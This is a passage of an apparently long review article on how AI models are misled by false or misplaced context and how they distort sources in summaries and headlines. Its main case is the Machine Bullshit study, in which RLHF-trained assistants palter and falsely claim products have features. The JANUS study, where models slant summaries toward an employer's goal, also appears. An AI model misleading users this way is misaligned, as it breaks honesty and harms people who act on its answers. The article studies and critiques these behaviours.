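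Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, used charts from scientific papers with a subtler frame, and let the models write freely. For 100 of the charts, GPT-4o rewrote the caption so that about 70 per cent remained accurate and the rest contained two or three false claims. These concerned secondary details, such as a minor trend or a comparison between neighbouring categories, and wrong numbers were off by 20 to 40 per cent.

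Each model then described the chart with the altered caption in view. For each false claim, a GPT-4o judge received the caption's statement and a true statement about the chart, in random order, and decided which one the description agreed with. The resistance score is the share of claims on which the description agreed with the chart, excluding claims it didn't mention. A separate quality score, out of 100, compares the description with an expert's, using a checklist of what a description should cover.

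| Model | Resistance to false claims | Quality with no caption | Quality with partly false caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.89 | 89.6 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.89 | 89.3 | 91.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.74 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.54 | 82.6 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.43 | 78.5 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.38 | 60.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.30 | 77.3 | 78.3 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.05 | 59.5 | 61.7 |

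The two best models repeated about one in nine of the false claims they addressed, and Phi-4 Multimodal repeated nearly all of them. Yet all eight models scored higher for quality with a partly false caption than with no caption. The accurate part of the caption helped them cover more of the checklist, which outweighed the errors they picked up from the false part. Someone who looked only at the quality score would conclude that the altered captions helped every model, including Phi-4.

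A model that describes the chart correctly without comment gets the same resistance score as one that warns the reader that the caption is wrong. But in a scientific workflow the warning would be far more useful, since the next reader will see the same caption.

Oamen and colleagues also put falsehoods in questions. Some questions stated a wrong value, while others presupposed something the chart did not contain, such as a benchmark line. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.76 for resisting wrong values and 0.63 for presuppositions. They conclude that presupposition was the most effective deception across all eight models, but their scores don't quite support this, since GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B both resisted presuppositions slightly better than wrong values.

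### True statements about the wrong occasion

In both picture experiments, the misleading text contains a false statement. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, separated text that is false from text that is true but doesn't apply. Their 959 multiple-choice questions each ask for a fact about a particular time, place or entity. Suppose one asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, which was $9. The researchers prepare three pieces of context:

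- the correct context, which gives $9 for that date
- a false context, which gives $10 for that date
- a true but out-of-scope context, which gives $10 for 1 January 2016.

The last two point to the same wrong answer, so the researchers can compare their effects on the same question.

The out-of-scope context is the closest thing in these experiments to false framing. Like the parade picture in the "Yemen is READY!" post, the 2016 wage is genuine material applied to the wrong occasion. Placing the figure under the question implies that it is relevant, much as Grice's maxim of Relation would predict, although the prompt doesn't state that it answers the question. The test is easier than the Yemen post in one respect, because the context includes its date and a photograph reused from another occasion usually doesn't.

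Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They tested each model only on the questions it had answered correctly without any context, which left between 388 and 512 questions per model. True but out-of-scope context led the models to the wrong answer on 29.26 per cent of these questions (95 per cent confidence interval 26.79 to 31.79), and false context did so on 75.38 per cent.

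OLMo-2-13B accounts for much of the first figure. True context misled it on 72.79 per cent of its questions, nearly as often as false context did. For the other five models, the rate with true context ranged from 16.40 to 26.07 per cent and averaged 20.55 per cent.

Even that lower average probably includes some lucky guesses. On a sample of 200 questions, the researchers rearranged the answer options and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all three orders. Without OLMo, true context then misled the models 9.5 per cent of the time and false context 56.3 per cent. The rate for true context also varied widely with the type of mismatch. Across all six models, it ranged from 7.6 per cent on one set of questions about places to 73.6 per cent when the context described a different entity with the same name. A single rate for "true but misleading" context therefore means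 little unless the kind of question is also reported.

Users often want a model to trust a supplied document over its own memory, and a model that does so will repeat the document's errors, so the higher rate for false context should not be read only as a worse failure. But answering a question about 2015 with the 2016 wage is a mistake however much the model is meant to trust the document.

Adding the correct context almost eliminated the effect of out-of-scope context, which then misled the models on only 0.91 per cent of questions. False context still misled them on 21.01 per cent, and this rate was 38.10 per cent when the false context came first but 3.91 per cent when the correct context did. This is fairly good news for search-augmented models, provided that the search finds the right page as well as the misplaced one, but a model shown a miscaptioned photograph may have no other source.

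Recognising the mismatch did not reliably prevent the error. In separate requests, the researchers asked each model whether a context applied to the question. The models correctly rejected the out-of-scope context only 62.42 per cent of the time. Even when they rejected it, they still chose the wrong answer it suggested on 20.34 per cent of the questions they had originally got right. In *TruthTrap*, Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) tested hints that were true but misleading. Models often misjudged these hints in isolation yet still used them in their answers, which matched the hinted option up to 77 per cent of the time. A model's judgement of a context therefore does not reliably predict whether that context will influence its answer.

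Wang and colleagues tried an obvious remedy, which was to tell the model to use only context that applies and to abstain if there is none. This roughly halved the errors caused by true context, from 29.26 to 15.06 per cent, but abstentions rose from 12.17 to 77.85 per cent and correct answers fell from 56.84 to 6.99 per cent. Those last two changes partly reflect models following the instruction, which asked for abstention in this condition. The drawback was clearer when the models had only the correct context, because their accuracy still fell from 98.68 to 91.26 per cent.

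In the multiple-choice format, a model had to choose one letter, so it couldn't give the answer that would serve a user best by explaining that the $10 figure was for 2016 and the question was about 2015. It also couldn't write the most misleading kind of prose, in which both dates appear but the wording leaves the reader with the wrong one.

### Different headlines for the same event

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, measured shifts in judgement rather than accuracy. They wrote five Chinese headlines for each of 60 events, half real and half invented. One headline was neutral, one used a negative verb, one used emotional wording with an approximate number, one took a positive angle and one used a passive construction. Four Chinese models (DeepSeek-v4-flash, MiMo-v2.5-pro, Dots3-note-preview and LongCat-2.0) used five-point scales to rate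 how severe the event was and how misleading the headline was.

Compared with the neutral headline, the emotional one raised severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and the positive one lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. Adding the article's body shrank the shift by 54 per cent for MiMo, 64 for LongCat, 75 for DeepSeek and 80 for Dots. If these reductions apply to the emotional headlines, a shift of about 0.16 to 0.35 points would remain.

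Without the article, the shift may not be an error, because the model has to infer the event's severity from the headline, and alarming words often do accompany worse events. The shift that remains when the article is included is harder to justify, because the article supplies the facts. The models also rated the emotional headlines as more misleading than the neutral ones, so they seem to have detected the slant in one task even though they were influenced by it in another.

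The invented headlines may exaggerate the effect. Zhou and Zhang also tested 29 pairs of published headlines, each with an objective and a manipulative version, and found a severity shift of 0.19 to 0.54 points. Such headlines are common enough to matter. Among 63,926 headlines from three Chinese outlets, the share with strong framing, such as suspense or threat, ranged from 6.8 per cent at Xinhua to 17.2 per cent at Jingchu Net.

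Twenty human participants rated the negative-verb headlines 0.76 points more misleading than the neutral ones, within the models' range of 0.33 to 1.06. Twenty people are too few to show whether models are more easily swayed than people. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the models' shifts. Its emotional headlines change both the tone and how precisely a number is stated, so the effect of either change alone is unknown.

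### Giving a model a reason to mislead

To test whether models create misleading frames themselves, researchers give them facts and an incentive to present those facts unfairly. Shi and colleagues call this incentive-sensitive evaluation, in which the experimenter varies the model's reason to deceive and checks whether its behaviour changes.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to its truth. The paper identifies four forms, including paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. In its main experiment, a model handles customer service for an online shop. The customer can see the prices of three products but not their features, and asks for one with a particular feature. The model has a list of the products' features, which is sometimes incomplete.

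The incentive came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give responses that raters prefer. Here the training rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The researchers compared Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B before and after this training.

In one conversation, a customer wants the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps very fine particles. The list shows that options A and C have one but doesn't specify option B's filter. Before the training, Llama-3-8B named A and C and recommended C at $302. Afterwards, it recommended B at $268 as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement" and praised it for being bagless, but did not mention that its filter was unknown. Almost everything in the second answer is true, but a customer with allergies could easily buy the wrong machine.

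An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, labelled the responses. In the shopping experiment, paltering rose by 57.8 per cent after training, more than any of the other three forms. The paper does not specify whether this increase is relative or in percentage points. Customer satisfaction also rose, with over 80 per cent of responses receiving the top rating. Paltering rose much less in settings further from the training, by 7.9 per cent on BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant, and by 4.1 per cent on political questions.

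The same training also produced plainer falsehoods. When a product lacked the requested feature, Llama-3-8B described it as having the feature 11.8 per cent of the time before training and 67.9 per cent afterwards. When the list left the feature unspecified, the rate rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. Direct multiple-choice questions about the features suggested that the models had become less likely to report the facts, rather than much more confused about them.

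Paltering is harder to catch than a claim that a product has a feature it lacks, which ordinary fact-checking would expose. By one measure in the paper, paltering also did more harm after training. Liang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much paltering and unverified claims each reduced the value of what customers chose. With training, the estimated loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss from unverified claims barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.53. These estimates describe associations within simulated shopping, so they are only suggestive about harm to real buyers.

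The paltering counts may be unreliable. In a check with 1,200 people, ten people judged each response for each form of bullshit. Their agreement on paltering was 0.11 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa for larger groups of raters, where zero means chance agreement and one means perfect agreement. The judge model matched the majority's verdict on 70 per cent of 30 responses, though it matched every time at least eight of the ten people agreed.

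Agreement was low partly because participants saw the conversation but not the private facts behind it, and a person who doesn't know what a speaker left out is unlikely to recognise a half-truth. Random errors by the judge would tend to obscure a difference between the models before and after training rather than create one, but a systematic error, such as treating an enthusiastic sales tone as paltering, could inflate it.

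*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes a milder change in models trained to win an audience's approval. In one example, the model's sales pitch made no claim about the product's materials before training. After training, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", a phrase too vague to be clearly false.

### Later models with the facts held fixed

Llama-2 and Llama-3 date from 2023 and 2024, and both versions in the training comparison were small. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested later models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but changed the prompt instead of the training. Each of their 160 scenarios gives a model six facts relevant to someone's decision, three favourable and three adverse. In one condition, the model writes a neutral summary. In the other, the prompt assigns it an institutional role and an employer that wants the summary to serve a goal, such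 as increasing enrolment. The facts and their order stay the same.

With a goal in the prompt, the 12 model configurations still included almost all the facts (98.85 per cent of the favourable ones and 98.52 per cent of the adverse ones), but they changed how they presented them. Favourable facts tended to come earlier, significantly so in 11 of the 12 configurations, and the wording became more favourable in all 12. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 could become "just $8,900".

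A judge model scored each mention of a fact as −1 if the wording worked against the goal, 0 if it was neutral and 1 if it favoured the goal. The average score rose by about 0.20, as much as if one mention in five had moved from neutral to favourable. GPT-5.4's rise of 0.196 was typical. DeepSeek V4 Flash's score rose by 0.174 with reasoning off and by 0.305 with reasoning on, the largest rise of any model. Across all measures, reasoning increased the distortion in some models and reduced it in others, and larger models were not consistently fairer. Legal scenarios produced almost no distortion, while media, workplace and financial scenarios produced the most.

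A metric that checks whether each fact appears, or whether the source supports each sentence, would find very little wrong with these summaries, so the experiment is relevant to whether faithfulness metrics can detect false framing. However, it is clearer that the summaries are slanted than that they are deceptive. Someone who reads a whole summary still sees nearly all the adverse facts, unlike the migraine patient, whose summary omits that the benefit disappeared.

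The models may have omitted so little because the list of facts was short. A summary can easily include six sentences, but a summary of a 40-page report has to leave most of it out, which gives the writer far more freedom to choose what to omit. Giannouris and colleagues fixed the list, which made the comparison clean but also made omission unusually unlikely.

The results for later models show that a stated goal can change how these models present the facts, but they don't confirm or refute the main finding of *Machine Bullshit*. Repeating the paper's experiment with a current model would require versions from before and after training on customer satisfaction, which outside researchers usually cannot get for proprietary systems.

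### Being misled and misleading

Better perception and more evidence can help a model that someone else's frame has misled. In both picture experiments, some of the most capable models were also the most resistant to the misleading frame. Providing the correct context undid most of the frame's effect in the question-answering experiment, and providing the article body did much the same for headlines. The high error rates among older and smaller models probably overstate the problem for today's strongest systems, although Wang and colleagues found no steady improvement with size within the Qwen3 family.

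Those remedies help less when a model has a reason to mislead. In the shopping experiment the assistant often had the relevant facts and failed to report them, and in the fixed-fact experiment every model had all six facts. GPT-5.2 followed the chart over a false caption 89 per cent of the time, yet the later GPT-5.4 slanted its wording for an employer about as much as the average model did. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the results are compatible. A model that reads a chart well enough to resist a false caption may still follow instructions from an employer with a goal too far to write a fair summary.

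In both kinds of experiment, the experimenter also creates the pressure being tested, by writing the false caption, selecting the misplaced fact or telling the model what its employer wants. This is the right way to establish cause, but the resulting rates apply only to prompts that contain such pressure. Measuring how often models distort a source when a user simply asks for a summary requires comparing ordinary summaries with their originals.

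## Comparisons of AI summaries and headlines with their sources

Researchers who compare ordinary summaries with their originals pick one property that a text can have or lack, such as a positive tone or a claim about patients in general. Human coders, or a classifier checked against human coders, label the source and the summary separately. The researchers then count the pairs in which the two labels differ.

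These counts show the direction of a model's changes, which a true-or-false check of each summary does not. If a model changes "the drug helped" to "the drug helps" in 48 summaries and makes the reverse change in three, it leans towards broader claims, even if each summary is defensible on its own.

### Broader claims in summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, coded 4,900 summaries by ten models. Four of the models were in wide use in early 2024, and the other six were current in March 2025. The ten models summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Three of the ten also summarised 100 full medical articles.

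The coders looked for three features in what each text said about results:

- A generic statement describes a whole category without giving a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- A present-tense statement extends a past result to the present. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them.
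- A recommendation tells readers what to do. One abstract described its results as supporting the Mediterranean diet for preventing further heart disease, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach.

A text with at least one of these features counted as generalized, and any other text as restricted. Two experts coded every text. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them independently, and agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.79 to 0.95.

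Peters and Chin-Yee used three main prompts. One asked for a summary, one added an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts were generalized. Only 20 of the abstracts were themselves generalized. A dash means the model did not receive that prompt for these abstracts.

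| Model | Plain | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The study's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. These percentages are net increases, calculated by subtracting the 20 abstracts that were already general from the counts in the table. With the plain prompt, for example, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 abstracts and narrowed three, a net increase of 45. Of the 80 abstracts that were restricted to begin with, ChatGPT-4o broadened 60 per cent and LLaMA 3.3 broadened 89 per cent.

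The Claude models did best, and Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between these models' summaries and the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries were broader than the abstract in 22 cases and narrower in two, a split that chance would rarely produce.

They also concluded that newer models tend to overgeneralize more. With the plain prompt, this is true within each developer's line of models, except for ChatGPT-4.5. But DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 both did slightly better than the older GPT-4 Turbo, so a model's age is a poor guide to how much it overgeneralizes. The researchers also ran the older models in the table at a fixed temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, but ran most of the newer ones through chat websites that do not disclose theirs. Temperature matters, because lowering it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized summary by 76 per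 cent.

The coding treats small and large changes alike. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of obesity-related cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" and still specified adults with obesity, but the coding counted this as a broader claim. Another abstract reported that two specified doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group. Its summary omits the doses, the duration and the lack of effect on body mass index, and adds a general claim of safety that a doctor might act on.

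Recommendations are the most worrying of the three features, but they contributed little to the broadening in the four older models, for which the paper gives a breakdown. With the plain prompt, each model added a recommendation in its summaries of three to six of the 200 abstracts, and removed recommendations slightly more often than it added them. Generic wording and the present tense accounted for nearly all the broadening.

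### What an odds ratio of 4.85 means

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with human summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest in which medical experts summarise research for other clinicians. The models' summaries were significantly more generalized than the articles, while the human summaries were not. The odds of generalization were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones (95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

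The paper's abstract describes the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalizations. But odds are not probabilities. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's:

odds ratio = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

Here *p* is the share of the models' summaries that are generalized, and *q* is the share of the human ones. An odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities only when the outcome is rare in both groups. With an odds ratio of 4.85, if *q* were 10 per cent, *p* would be 35 per cent, or 3.5 times as high. If *q* were 30 per cent, *p* would be about 68 per cent, a little over twice as high. If *q* were 50 per cent, *p* would be 83 per cent, about 1.7 times as high.

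With the plain prompt, 89 of LLaMA 3.3's summaries of the medical abstracts were generalized, compared with 20 of the abstracts themselves. That is about four and a half times as many, but the odds ratio from the same counts is much larger, at about 32.

The figure of 4.85 also averages over very different systems. It combines six sets of 100 summaries, four from GPT-4 Turbo and one each from ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. Compared with the human summaries, the odds ratio was about 2 for one GPT-4 Turbo set and about 29 for the DeepSeek set. The comparison included no Claude models, so it doesn't cover the models that stayed closest to the abstracts. The human writers were also specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have generalized more.

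### Asking for accuracy

Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies made generalized claims more likely. Across all the abstract summaries, the odds of such a claim were 1.90 times as high with the accuracy prompt as with the plain one (95 per cent interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who try not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop, but they did not test this. The extra instruction may instead have produced longer summaries. A single generic sentence makes a whole summary count as generalized, so a longer summary has more chances to include one, and the regression controlled for temperature, prompt and repeated testing but not for length. The step-by-step prompt also raised the number of generalized summaries for DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4o, which fits the length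 explanation, but it lowered the number for LLaMA 3.3 and had no significant effect overall.

### Is the abstract the right baseline?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a commentary on the study, Grawitch objects to treating the abstract's wording as the limit of what a summary may claim. Grawitch argues that abstracts in elite medical journals are unusually cautious and that readers expect a summary to do some interpreting. Researchers themselves go well beyond their abstracts when they discuss what their results mean. The study's coding detects every departure from the abstract's wording but cannot separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

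The last point is right, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept much of it. They did not assess whether the broader claims were warranted, and they note that generic statements can help explain science. But they reply that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get one with the same scope as the text.

Abstracts may themselves overstate results. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an open-weight OpenAI model rate how strongly articles stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. This evidence is limited because a language model did the rating, and the strength of a claim is not quite the same as its scope. Still, if medical abstracts already overstate their results, a summary that broadens them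 further adds to the overstatement.

Omitting a finding's scope is also easier to defend when the readers are experts, who may supply it themselves. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the blood thinner enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" in preventing clots after hip or knee replacement. An orthopaedic surgeon would probably assume that this came from a trial with particular doses and a limited follow-up, but a patient might not. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generic claims differently. Even an expert cannot recover a specific finding that the summary has dropped, such as dulaglutide's lack of effect on body mass index.

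### Does the finding hold for models of 2026?

Grawitch tried the three prompts with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article. The broader claims did not reliably appear. The test covered only one article and is, as Grawitch says, an anecdote, but it is a reason not to assume the 2025 rates still apply.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) provides much more evidence on recent models, for a harder task in which systems searched the web and wrote long reports with citations. In the paper's terms, a conclusion is "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but as a whole it is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. One report, for instance, concluded that image-recognition models of a certain type need substantially fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting. The cited papers supported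 such advantages only in particular comparisons, and some contained evidence against them.

Their method, SmoothScore, uses language models at each step. It extracts a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, it searches all the cited documents twice, first for support and then for anything that limits or contradicts the conclusion. It groups the results by topic so that it compares like with like. A judge model then scores the conclusion from 1, for no smoothing, to 5, for a fundamentally misleading claim. A score of 3 or more means the smoothing is material.

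On ResearcherBench, one of four sets of research questions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 27.4 per cent for GPT Sol 5.6, 28.9 for GPT Luna 5.6, 51.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, 59.5 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93.4 for Gemini Deep Research. The share was at least about 22 per cent for every system on all four sets.

The true rates may be lower. In a check of 73 conclusions, a human annotator agreed with the judge on only 62 per cent of those it had scored 3 or more. But two human annotators also disagreed with each other fairly often, with a kappa of 0.62 on whether a conclusion scored 3 or more.

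In 2026, models still state conclusions more strongly than their sources do, at least for research reports. The 2025 study's more specific findings seem to hold up less well. Claude models stayed closest to the abstracts in that study, but here they smoothed about twice as many conclusions as the two GPT models. Asking for care also no longer made the problem worse. With instructions to match each claim to its evidence, Sonnet 5's share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 61 to 44 per cent on a slightly smaller set of questions, and Luna's fell from 29 to 26. These instructions may have worked because they were more specific than telling a model to avoid inaccuracies.

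Part of the problem was that the systems opened few of the documents they cited. Luna opened 19 per cent and Sonnet 5 only 2 per cent, and they relied on search results for the rest. When Singha Roy and colleagues supplied the full documents along with the instructions, the shares fell to 12 per cent for Luna and 25 per cent for Sonnet 5. This remedy would not have helped in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, where every model already had the full text. Repeating that experiment with current models, on single abstracts and with the same coding rules, would show whether they still broaden claims they have read in full.

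### Changes of tone and position

A summary can also keep a claim's scope but change its tone. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* by using GPT-4o-mini instead of human coders to label each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. Their framing-change score is the share of source-summary pairs with different labels. The sources were 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN.

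For the reviews, the label changed in 14.5 to 16 per cent of summaries by GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama 3 models, and in 34.5 per cent of those by Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. For the interviews, it changed in 21.9 to 26.2 per cent of summaries across all four models. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and few people would choose systems like them today.

Most of the changes were smaller than a full reversal between positive and negative. In reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which accounted for 21.2 of Phi-3-mini's 34.5 percentage points. Reversals occurred in at most 4 per cent of any model's review summaries and under 1 per cent of its interview summaries. A neutral summary of an enthusiastic review leaves out useful information, but it puts a shopper at less risk than a positive summary of a complaint.

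The classifier's own errors also inflate the score. If it mislabelled 5 per cent of texts at random, nearly 10 per cent of pairs with the same tone would register as changed, because an error in either text produces a false change. The score is therefore more useful for comparing models such as Phi-3-mini than for estimating how often readers get the wrong impression.

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether summaries favour the start of a text. They divided each source into thirds and used embeddings to measure how similar the summary was to each third. They counted a summary as biased towards the beginning if its similarity to the first third exceeded that to the middle third by more than 0.05. Between 4.0 and 7.6 per cent of summaries met this criterion, depending on the model and the material.

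This measure misses an important case. Suppose a review praises a pair of headphones in its first two thirds and reports in the last third that they broke within a week. A summary that covers the praise evenly and omits the breakage would pass, because the measure never compares the beginning with the end. It can also flag a good summary, since many reviewers state their verdict in the first sentence.

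### Quotations and headlines

Headlines leave little room for qualifications, and quotations give them the added authority of the speaker's own words. *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2023) studies "contextomized" quotations, which differ in meaning from anything quoted in the article, in Korean headlines written before 2020. In one article, a financial expert warned, "If we do not maintain our fiscal health, we may end up like Greece." The headline quoted the expert as saying that a Greek-style debt crisis was on the horizon. Dropping the "if" turned a conditional warning into a prediction and an attack on the government.

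Two journalism students labelled the headlines after eight rounds of training, when their agreement on 200 articles had reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. The researchers sampled 2,000 articles and set aside those whose headline quotation appeared word for word in the text. Of the remaining 1,600, 814 had a contextomized quotation, meaning one whose meaning had changed, and 786 had one that was reworded but kept its meaning. Human editors were evidently contextomizing quotations long before language models wrote headlines.

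Song and colleagues then built a detector, QuoteCSE. It is trained to place the embedding of a headline quotation close to that of the best-matching quotation in the article, and far from those of the article's other quotations and of quotations in other articles. The article's other quotations are the most useful contrast because they share the headline quotation's topic, so the model has to learn differences in meaning, not just topic. Training without them lowered F1 from 0.77 to 0.67.

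QuoteCSE's F1 of 0.77 is modest. Labeling every quotation contextomized would score about 0.67 on that category, since half the examples belong to it, and an ordinary language model trained on the same labels scored 0.75. QuoteCSE often misclassified headlines that fairly combined two remarks. One headline quoted an interviewee as describing "Prison-like conditions" and "Poor food", which the interviewee had said in separate sentences. QuoteCSE compares a headline with one quotation at a time, so it found no match.

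AI systems now write headlines and news alerts. Apple suspended its AI-written notification summaries for news apps in January 2025, after one of them falsely attributed to the BBC a report that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. Google has used AI to rewrite publishers' headlines in Discover, its news feed. Anyone who opened the BBC's article could see that the Mangione alert was false. A rewritten headline that dropped an "if", as the Korean one did, would be harder to catch, because most of its words would still match the article. Coding like that of Song and colleagues would suit these products well, with the publisher's article as the source.

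### Where coders disagree

How much coders agree in these studies depends a lot on what they have to judge. Agreement was high on tense and generic wording, which are largely matters of grammar, and, after two weeks of training, on whether a headline quotation kept its meaning. It was lower on whether a conclusion goes materially beyond its evidence. In the shopping experiment of *Machine Bullshit*, where people had to recognise misleading uses of true statements, agreement was close to chance. The most repeatable measures are therefore only indirect evidence of whether a text misleads its readers, and direct judgments of this are less consistent.

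The difficulty remains when a model does the coding. A model will apply its instructions more consistently than a group of people, but *Machine Bullshit* and SmoothScore both had to validate their judges against people who disagreed with one another. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) also cites evidence that models give inflated scores to text that resembles their own writing.

Coding a single, well-defined qualification is one way to get closer to the reader's question without losing agreement. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) does this for clinical notes. It pairs each expression of uncertainty in the source with the diagnosis or finding it applies to, such as "possible" with "pneumonia", and looks for the same finding in the summary. The first rate measures how often the finding appears in the summary. For findings that do appear, a second rate measures how often the level of uncertainty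 stays the same, and a third measures how often the summary adds doubt. A summary that omits the pneumonia therefore scores differently from one that turns it into a definite diagnosis, which matters because the two errors could lead a doctor to opposite mistakes.

A coding scheme based on wording can miss omissions, as the migraine passage from the start shows. Peters and Chin-Yee's rules would flag the bare claim "The drug cuts migraine days by 20 per cent" because it is in the present tense and mentions no trial. They would not flag the excerpt, which is in the past tense, gives the number of women and recommends nothing, even though it leaves out that the benefit disappeared. To catch that omission, a coder has to start from the source and check what the excerpt leaves out, as SmoothScore does when it searches the cited documents for evidence against a claim.

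## Audits of deployed assistants by journalists and fact-checkers

An audit tests a finished product, such as ChatGPT or Gemini. The auditor types in an ordinary question, saves the answer with its links, and asks someone who knows the subject to check it. The answer depends on the language model, but also on which pages the search returned, company instructions the user never sees, and how the app displays its sources. Experiments that give a model a fixed text leave out these other factors. An audit can therefore show what people using a product could have read on a particular date, and whether a rival product did better. It is much worse at finding causes, because the auditor usually can't see what text the model received before it answered.

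### The EBU-BBC study

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest audits of this kind. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and were not chosen to provoke errors. Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks for the test.

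Journalists at the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them. They judged five things:

- accuracy, with a separate question about direct quotations
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources support the claims
- whether the answer separates opinion from fact
- editorialization, where the assistant adds a value judgement that readers might attribute to the broadcaster
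- context, meaning whether a non-expert gets an answer that is complete and not misleading.

On each criterion a journalist could record no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant accuracy issue, for example, was one that could materially mislead the reader.

Overall, 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31 per cent, followed by accuracy at 20, context at 14 and distinguishing opinion from fact at 6. Editorialization affected 6 per cent of the 2,221 answers that referred to a broadcaster's material. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12 per cent had significant problems with those quotations.

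The table gives the percentage of each assistant's answers that had significant issues. The accuracy column leaves out quotations, so its total is 17 per cent, not 20. The quotations column covers only answers that contained a quotation.

| Assistant | Any issue | Sourcing | Accuracy | Context | Opinion versus fact | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
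| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 18 | 23 | 6 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 14 | 13 | 6 | 20 |
| All four | 45 | 31 | 17 | 14 | 6 | 12 |

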